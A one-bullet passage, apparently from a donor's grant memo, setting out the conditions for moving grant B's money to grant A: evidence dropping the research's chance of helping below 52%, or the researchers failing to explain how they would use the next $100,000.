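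- **What would change the grant:** The donor will move grant B's money to grant A if new evidence puts the chance that the research helps below 52%, or if the researchers can't explain how they would use the next $100,000. The donor will review both questions before each annual payment.
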